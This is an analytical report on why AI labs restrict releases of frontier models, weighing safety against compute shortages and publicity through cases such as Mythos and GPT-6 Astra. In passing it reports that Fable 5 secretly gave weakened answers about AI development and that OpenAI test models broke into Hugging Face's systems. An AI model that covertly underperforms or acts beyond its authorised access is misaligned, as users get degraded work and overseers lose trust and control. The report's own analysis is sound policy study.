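Access that people can sell, or earn by promoting the product, suggests marketing. It makes no sense as a safety measure, because someone who buys a code on eBay has not passed any check. A lab that is short of computing capacity needn't care who uses each place, but it shouldn't hand out codes that generate more codes. Since a lab can forbid resale in its terms without enforcing the ban, observers should check whether it closes resellers' accounts.

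If a lab withholds only a risky ability rather than the whole model, its motive is more likely safety than a shortage of computing capacity. A question about hacking takes roughly as much computing to answer as an equally long question about gardening, so a lab that lacks chips has no reason to block only hacking. A lab that fears hacking has good reason to block it and sell the rest. A lab seeking publicity might withhold either, though it would normally rather show off an ability than block it. But a lab with no reliable filter must withhold the whole model to block one ability, and Anthropic had no such filter for Mythos in April 2026.

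A filter can also protect the lab's business. Fable 5 secretly gave weakened answers about AI development, which may have had this effect. According to Stratechery, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after complaints it began openly sending such requests to an older model. Stratechery predicts that Anthropic will restrict outside developers' access in the name of safety while offering more of its models' abilities through its own products. If that happens, observers should ask why the same ability is more dangerous in another company's product. There could be a good reason, since a lab may find its own product easier to monitor.

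A safety restriction should end when the safeguards are good enough, when defenders have caught up, or when people can get the same ability elsewhere. A capacity shortage should end when chips arrive, the model becomes cheaper to run, or the price rises. A shortage created for branding should end when the lab is ready to sell to the people it has attracted. But safeguards and computing capacity both tend to improve over time, so a lab can truthfully cite a recent improvement in either on almost any release date.

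A condition is more convincing if the lab announced it in advance. Anthropic made wider access to Mythos depend on sufficient safeguards, as Axios noted, but it did not define "sufficient" in a way outsiders could measure. Outsiders therefore could not check in June whether Anthropic had met its condition.

OpenAI had a more precise rule for GPT-6 Astra, set out in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was already using the framework in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level of biological risk.

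In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws but did not build a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below Critical. OpenAI says Astra did build one, which escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Branding or a shortage of chips would give a lab little reason to write a rule for Critical ratings months or years ahead. Still, an alarming rating can be good publicity, and OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results, with some freedom to decide what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one.

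Outside testers should be able to confirm a real danger, and should find less than the lab claimed if it invented or exaggerated the danger for publicity. But confirmation does not rule out a capacity shortage, because a lab can run short of computers whether or not its model is dangerous. A lab can also influence the findings by choosing sympathetic testers or giving them easy targets.

Outside tests of Mythos only partly supported Anthropic's warning. *That Mythos moment*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's account of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, notes that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack and sometimes failed when close to success. *The myths of Mythos*, from the think tank CEPA, attributes part of the alarm to a deliberate public relations campaign for regulation that would suit the industry. It adds that the leading intelligence agencies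 have probably had similar abilities for years. That may be true, but CEPA also accepts that Mythos makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws. A model might give these abilities to criminals who could never have afforded an intelligence agency's methods.

The last thing an outsider can check is how much the lab gives up by restricting a release. A lab that wants publicity should try to give up as little as possible, while a cautious lab may give up a lot. A lab with no spare computing capacity loses few sales, because it could not have served many more customers. Labs can exaggerate their losses by counting those customers anyway.

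### Five launches compared

| | New Bing (2023) | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, so below market clearing | Not on sale | High list price, with free credits; clearing price unknown | Apparently the same as GPT-5.5, but money could not buy entry | Subscribers to the dearest individual plan first in line; money could not buy the hacking tools |
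| Early users | People who adopted Microsoft's products | Chosen partners in AI and security | Large technology firms and open-source maintainers | About 20 organisations that the government approved | Vetted organisations |
| Resale or promotion | Places earned by installing an app and changing settings | None | None allowed | None known | None known |
| What the lab withheld | The whole product | The larger versions | The whole model | All three versions | The whole model briefly, the hacking tools for longer |
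| What ended the restriction | Unclear; the queue lasted about five weeks | A staged plan, after others had made copies | New safeguards and a lower price, in a successor model | Government clearance | For subscribers, a staged rollout; vetting continued for the hacking tools |
| What the lab gave up | Little | Little revenue, some goodwill among researchers | Unclear, because its computers may have been full | Up to 13 days of wider sales | Some early sales, and some legitimate security work |
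| Written criterion | None known | A date for review, but no threshold | None that required the restriction | None; OpenAI rated it below Critical | Yes, for cyber risk |
| Outside evidence of danger | Erratic behaviour in public use | Some, but little misuse followed | Substantial, with doubts about severity | Officials thought it comparable to Mythos | Strong, from later tests |
| Most likely explanation | Limited capacity, with a queue ordered for marketing | Caution, with deliberate publicity | Safety and capacity | The government's request | Safety for the hacking tools; unclear for the subscribers' wait |

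Some rows matter much more than others, so an observer shouldn't just count how many favour each motive. For Bing, the fact that people could earn places by installing Microsoft's app is nearly enough to show a marketing motive.

Capacity played no part in the GPT-2 decision, which leaves caution and publicity, and OpenAI openly wanted both.

Most of the GPT-5.6 column describes what the government wanted. OpenAI itself did not act like a company trying to prolong a shortage. On the first day, it said it expected to admit more companies the following week, Axios reported. It also used the preview to check whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work, which gave it a practical reason to start with a few users who would report problems.

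The price row helps divide the Astra launch into two parts. Pro subscribers were first in line for wider access, but they are not obviously less likely to misuse a model than people on cheaper plans, so this order makes more sense as a way to manage capacity or reward good customers. However, no subscription included the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some companies and agencies from fixing their own weaknesses. Safety explains this restriction much better than capacity or branding does.

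### What it costs a lab to hold a model back

A lab's caution is easier to believe if it is expensive, and withholding a model is expensive only if the lab has spare computers to run it. Suppose a new model would attract 30 more units of demand a day, and the lab earns $1 million on each. If the lab has enough idle computers to serve them, withholding the model for 60 days costs it $1.8 billion.

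If existing customers already use all of the lab's computers, the lab can serve new customers only by turning away existing ones. It then loses money by waiting only if the new customers would pay more. If they would pay 20% more, the lab loses $6 million a day, or $360 million over the 60 days.

Suppose the restriction also brings publicity worth $500 million. The lab with full computers then gains by restricting the model even if it thinks the model is harmless, so outsiders can't infer what it believes from its decision. The lab with idle computers still loses $1.3 billion on balance. It would accept that loss only if it thought an immediate release would do at least as much damage, either to its own business or to people it cares about.

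Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that forgoing sales can signal product quality, because a lost sale costs a good firm less than a bad one. Withholding a model can similarly signal caution, because a lab that expects harm has less to lose by waiting than a lab that expects none. But when labs have no spare computing capacity, neither kind loses much by waiting, so the signal is weak.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the costly signals that governments and AI companies can send into four kinds:

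- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are ones the sender pays at the start, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs are ones it will pay in future, such as the cost of continued checks on a system.
- Reducible costs are ones it pays at the start but may recover, such as investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

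Lost sales during a preview are closest to installment costs, because they grow each day the lab waits. Anthropic had accepted this kind of cost before, when it delayed its first Claude model until another company had released a similar one.

Even a large sacrifice may not be convincing if the possible reward is much larger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States might persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that if a country's sacrifices only convey good intentions, rivals will struggle to tell whether it is restrained or aggressive, because an aggressive country might gladly make the same sacrifices while it waits for an enormous gain.

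A lab that is about to sell shares is in a similar position, though the stakes are far lower. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, its annual revenue rate was $30 billion, or about $5.2 billion over the nine weeks before it released Fable 5. Its valuation rose by $585 billion between early April and the end of June. If the restriction caused just 1% of that rise, it was worth more to shareholders than those nine weeks of revenue. There is no way to tell whether it did, and the company's rapid growth probably mattered much more. But losing some sales would not prove that Anthropic had acted against its financial interest.

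Patell and Guest also warn that intentions can change after a signal. They have governments in mind, but a lab that was sincerely cautious in April could have become less cautious after filing to sell shares.

It is hard to estimate how much revenue the Mythos restriction cost Anthropic, because outsiders don't know when the company would otherwise have launched the model. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held it back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. He may have been counting from around late February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely, about three and a half months before Fable 5 came out. But any lab would spend some of that time testing a new model and preparing to sell it.

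Amodei's comments about computing capacity don't settle the matter either. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that a company with enough demand can get more capacity, though it "might just take a month or two". If so, withholding Mythos may have cost Anthropic little in April and a good deal by June. But the restriction lasted two months, so his remark is also consistent with Anthropic waiting for more capacity.

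A better example of Anthropic giving up revenue is its decision to cut off access to its models in China, which Amodei said in the same interview cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant fraction of revenue. Anthropic may have had competitive reasons too, since it has accused rival labs of copying its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the company frustrating and its safety culture inadequate, but grants that it sometimes does good things "at substantial cost". A record like this is a reason to start with a higher probability that Anthropic restricted Mythos for safety, but it isn't separate evidence about that decision.

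Some precautions use computing that a lab short of chips could otherwise use to serve more customers. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This monitoring is therefore a better sign of concern about safety than a waitlist is, although businesses will also pay for an AI agent that stays within its instructions.

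Delays in training can be expensive too, because they hold back the lab's next product. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It postponed some larger training runs for longer, and resumed a major one on August 28. These pauses gave OpenAI no exclusive product to advertise, but even if it cared only about its reputation, it might have paused to avoid another embarrassing security failure.

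OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for automated attempts to get around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The work may have been valuable, but the amount spent is little evidence of sincerity.

### Sincere restrictions can still sell

A lab can restrict a model for safety and still benefit from the publicity. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for public relations professionals, explains that buyers who can't test a product judge it by who has access, who is worried and how seriously the company seems to take the risks. A restriction gives buyers all three signals, whether or not the lab intended it as advertising.

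PRmoment also notes that restricting Mythos drew regulators' attention, and that a company known for controlling access has more to lose when that control fails.

Stratechery argues that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company believes them. The newsletter calls their fit with Anthropic's business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If Stratechery is right, proof of Anthropic's sincerity would not settle the question, because people examine convenient beliefs less carefully than inconvenient ones. A company can be honest about its reasons and still restrict more than the danger justifies.

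We can ask what a lab would have done in different circumstances, rather than whether it is sincere. Would it have restricted access if the model had been harmless? What if there had been no publicity to gain?

Suppose a restriction would cost a lab $10 million in sales. The lab will impose it if preventing harm and gaining publicity are together worth more than that to the lab.

- If it values safety at $12 million and publicity at $3 million, it would restrict access without the publicity but not without the danger. Safety is the motive that made the difference.
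- If the figures are the other way round, publicity made the difference.
- If it values safety at $7 million and publicity at $5 million, neither is enough alone. Remove either one and the lab opens access.
- If it values each at $12 million, either is enough alone. Remove one and nothing changes.

People would probably say the lab has mixed motives in both of the last two cases, but the consequences differ. A lab that needs both safety and publicity as reasons to restrict a model might stop restricting dangerous models once the public lost interest in them. A lab for which either reason is enough would keep restricting them, but it might also restrict a harmless model for the publicity.

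These questions are easier to answer about particular decisions than about a whole launch. Microsoft would probably have needed a queue for the new Bing even if nobody had written about it, but it would not have let people jump the queue by changing their browser settings unless it wanted to promote its products. OpenAI would have had little reason to keep Astra's hacking abilities from paying customers if they had been harmless. But without the publicity, it might have waited a few days to announce the model, until subscribers could use it.

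If Mythos had been harmless, Anthropic would probably have sold it to developers, though perhaps not to subscribers. Without the prospect of publicity, the danger and the shortage would have remained, so Anthropic would probably still have restricted it. Publicity may have influenced the announcement more than the restriction. Anthropic could have tried to give the same organisations access privately, but about 50 organisations would have struggled to keep the secret, and a public warning gave other companies a reason to improve their defences.

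### How much outsiders can know

Soon after the Mythos announcement, the Financial Times wrote that it was "impossible, from the outside," to distinguish how much of such a restriction came from self-interest and how much from caution. Outsiders still can't assign percentages to the two motives in the case of Mythos. If danger and limited capacity were each enough to prevent a general release, there may be no correct percentages.

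But the newspaper's claim is too pessimistic as a general rule. Outsiders can often tell whether a motive affected a particular decision, even if they can't say how much each motive contributed to the launch as a whole. They also know more than they did in April, because Anthropic has since expanded its list, added safeguards and cut its price, and independent testers have examined several of the models.

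Accusations from competitors add very little evidence. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that Altman publicly accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, while OpenAI told investors that the real problem was a lack of computing power. Both explanations could be partly right, but OpenAI would have had reason to offer either one even if it were false.

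Outsiders can detect marketing more easily than they can rule it out. A company that rewards people for promoting its product leaves obvious evidence, but a lab can benefit from the attention its precautions bring without doing anything unusual. For Mythos, the most useful missing fact is how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had in April, which outsiders can't learn without the company's internal figures.

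## What would let outsiders check a safety reason?

Outsiders could learn more about a lab's real reasons for restricting a model if the lab said in advance when it would do so, if people without a stake in the company could inspect its records, or if the law penalized false explanations. All three measures exist in some form, but mostly for other purposes.

### Written thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four dangers that call for stronger precautions. A model might help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, help well-funded teams develop new ones, sabotage the organisations that rely on it, or greatly speed up AI research. Hacking is not on the list, so the policy could not have required the restriction on Mythos, however good the model was at finding flaws.

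Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one careful lab paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a model only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in automating AI research. On April 2, five days before it announced Mythos, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, but didn't say which.

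OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does cover hacking. OpenAI can't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI published its warning about GPT-6 Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on August 7, the day after concluding that the model might be Critical. Outsiders therefore had a dated claim almost four weeks before the launch, and later tests could have contradicted it.

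OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. That delay followed from the framework. The limits on Astra's hacking tools followed from it less directly, since vetting users is one way to reduce the risk. But the framework doesn't explain why subscribers had to wait for a version whose safeguards OpenAI already considered sufficient, or why GPT-5.6 went to only about 20 organisations.

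Labs can also rewrite their own thresholds. OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still rated Astra Critical two weeks later, so the rewrite doesn't look like a way to avoid the label.

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold was hard to apply. A model crosses it if AI progress reaches twice its usual rate and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing and efficiency combined, a year at twice that rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic has to estimate both the normal rate and how much of the increase is due to AI.

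### Did Anthropic miss its own deadline?

Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its view of catastrophic risks. The discussion was due when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days after it determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on February 24, and the company published its discussion 42 days later, on April 7.

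*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this was probably too late. Many of the launch partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) mentions an earlier release to "a small set of external customers". If that release was a public deployment, Anthropic should have published the discussion then. Claude, Anthropic's own model, flagged this problem while the post's section on the 30-day rule was being drafted.

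The author finds the 30-day rule less clear. Anthropic judged the risk of harmful actions by Mythos itself to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as significant. The 30 days also start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that.

One commenter replied that a public deployment most naturally means one the public can use. The commenter thought a passage in the system card that suggests otherwise might be left over from an earlier document or an earlier plan to release the model generally. Others pointed out that Anthropic had cited the public-deployment rule when explaining its discussion of the risks. One had lost patience with commitments that turn out to be weaker than they sounded.

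The commenter's reading is reasonable, but it would leave the policy with no rule for limited previews such as Anthropic's release of Mythos. The July version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, doesn't define public deployment either.

All this is better evidence of how carefully Anthropic follows its procedures than of why it restricted Mythos. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers could decide whether the discussion was late, but they will not check whether a restriction was justified.

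### Outside testers and auditors

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, for testing. Such tests don't measure a lab's spare computing capacity, and the testers depend on the lab for access.

An auditor with access to internal records would learn more, such as when executives decided to restrict a model, how much demand they expected and how many chips were free. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. An auditor hired to check those controls might never ask whether a safety restriction was really due to a capacity shortage, unless the contract required it.

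The auditor would have to decide whether chips reserved for research count as spare capacity. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a leaked investor letter estimating that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If the auditor didn't count those chips as spare, a lab could truthfully report a shortage.

Anthropic's policy already describes a suitable reviewer, someone with relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. But the policy requires one only in limited cases, mainly when a report on Anthropic's most capable models leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to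 an employee's. They might see executives make a decision instead of having to reconstruct it later.

Amodei earlier compared independent monitoring to bank regulation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects that bank regulation works only because the government can impose serious penalties. An auditor who catches a lab giving a false reason may be able to do little more than publish the finding or resign.

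Labs also have good reasons not to publish everything an auditor sees. Details of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers, and knowing how many spare chips a lab has would help its competitors. Anthropic's policy lets it redact material for legal, commercial, safety and privacy reasons, though it must disclose each redaction. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

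A reviewer can avoid part of this problem by publishing its conclusion without the evidence. For Mythos, the reviewer could say only whether Anthropic had enough capacity in April to sell the model to any developer at the list price. Anthropic could also publish old figures, since its spare capacity figures for April would probably be of little use to a competitor in December.

### What a company tells its investors

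A company that offers shares to the American public must describe its business in a registration statement, where a falsehood carries more legal risk than in a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue over a false statement or misleading omission that a reasonable investor would have considered important. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, according to the Associated Press. If a falsehood came to light and pushed the price $5 below that, the company could owe as much as $4.9 billion.

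Anthropic's filings contain some evidence about its computing capacity. According to Fortune, the company reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company with plenty of capacity wouldn't usually buy more at high prices, so capacity was probably scarce between July and September. But quarterly totals can't show whether Anthropic could have served Mythos to everyone in April.

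Securities law also makes statements about safety thresholds more informative. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report on a model past this threshold.

Liability for misleading investors is most useful against a company that hides bad news. If a chip shortage were costing a lab a lot of sales, leaving that out of a prospectus would be legally risky, so an admission is more likely to appear there than in a press release. But a prospectus is unlikely to reveal the reason behind one launch, because lawyers tend to write broad warnings, such as that a company may delay products for safety, capacity or legal reasons, which remain true whichever reason applied.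 A two-month restriction on one model may also matter too little to investors for a false explanation to be illegal.

### Laws against false scarcity

If a lab says that only 500 places are left when it has room for everyone, it is making a false claim about supply. But a lab might really have only 500 places because it is short of chips, and say the limit is for safety. Rules against invented shortages don't cover this second case, because the shortage is real, though more general rules against misleading customers might.

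| Law | Invented shortage | Real restriction, false reason |
|---|---|---|
| US: Federal Trade Commission Act | Illegal if likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices; a 2022 staff report gives false low-stock and high-demand messages as examples | The same general test |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An outright ban on false time limits meant to rush buyers; other false claims about availability are illegal if likely to affect a decision | Illegal if likely to affect a decision; the directive specifically mentions false information about a trader's motives |
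| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Much the same as in the EU | Illegal if likely to affect a decision, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

All three could therefore apply to a false safety reason in principle, but a regulator would have to show that the reason was likely to influence customers. The reason might influence them if they kept paying for a subscription while they waited for a model they thought was too dangerous to sell. The EU and UK rules also protect consumers rather than businesses, and the early users of Mythos were organisations.

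If a model is both dangerous and too expensive to serve widely, safety is a true reason for limiting its release. A regulator would then have to argue that the lab misled people by not mentioning cost. Regulators can demand internal documents, which may reveal more about a lab's motives than any fine would.

California's SB 53 addresses safety claims more directly by forbidding developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so exaggerating a smaller danger might be legal. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic was earning about every 18 minutes in April 2026.

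### Publishing who gets in and what ends the restriction

Labs could make their reasons easier to check by publishing, on the day they restrict a model, who qualifies for access and what would end the restriction. For example, Anthropic could have announced in April that a wider release depended on outsiders failing to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. The public could then have seen in June whether Anthropic had met that condition.

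On November 30 Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A date is an improvement on April's open-ended restriction, but only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied. The delay came 11 days after the company went public, so it can't have been meant to raise the price of the shares it sold then.

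Publishing precise criteria has disadvantages. Impostors would learn what to write on an application, and attackers might target approved users to steal their access. A lab could also design its safeguards to pass the announced test rather than to stop attackers. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. A lab could publish the general criteria and give the details to an auditor, though outsiders would then have to trust the auditor.

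### A waiting period that starts at public release

Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a better one. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) suggests a wait of at least 90 days that starts only when the public can use the model. The public version could have filters, and might even refuse to do advanced AI research.

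Patel wants to make AI development safer and limit the power of the leading lab, but the rule would also discourage labs from giving false safety reasons. A lab can now hold a model back from customers while using it to build the next one. Under Patel's rule, withholding a model would slow the lab's own research, so the lab would be worse off even if its computers were full and it had no sales to lose.

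Patel's rule could delay a developer's own work for months. Anthropic says it used Mythos for research and training while the model was restricted. Under the rule, it could not have used Mythos to build a successor until September 7, 90 days after the release of Fable 5 and more than six months after its staff first had Mythos.

Some people think the best unreleased models are too dangerous for the public. Patel replies that a lab that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't let it build its successor. He compares doing so to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. His argument is good if the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, but weaker if the danger is misuse, which was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos. Anthropic's researchers probably wouldn't use a model to commit crimes such as bank robbery, as criminals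 might if it were public.

The rule would also pressure labs to release models before their safeguards were ready, since each week of delay would hold up their research. A lab short of chips might offer the model at a price nobody would pay, so the rule would have to define what counts as a public release.

AdamYedidia supports the proposal but doubts that a trouble-free period of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe enough to build its successor. The wait might also slow labs less than it seems, because their researchers could keep using the previous model. This is why Gould and Bostock estimate, using a published model of AI progress, that Amodei's 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by only about four months.
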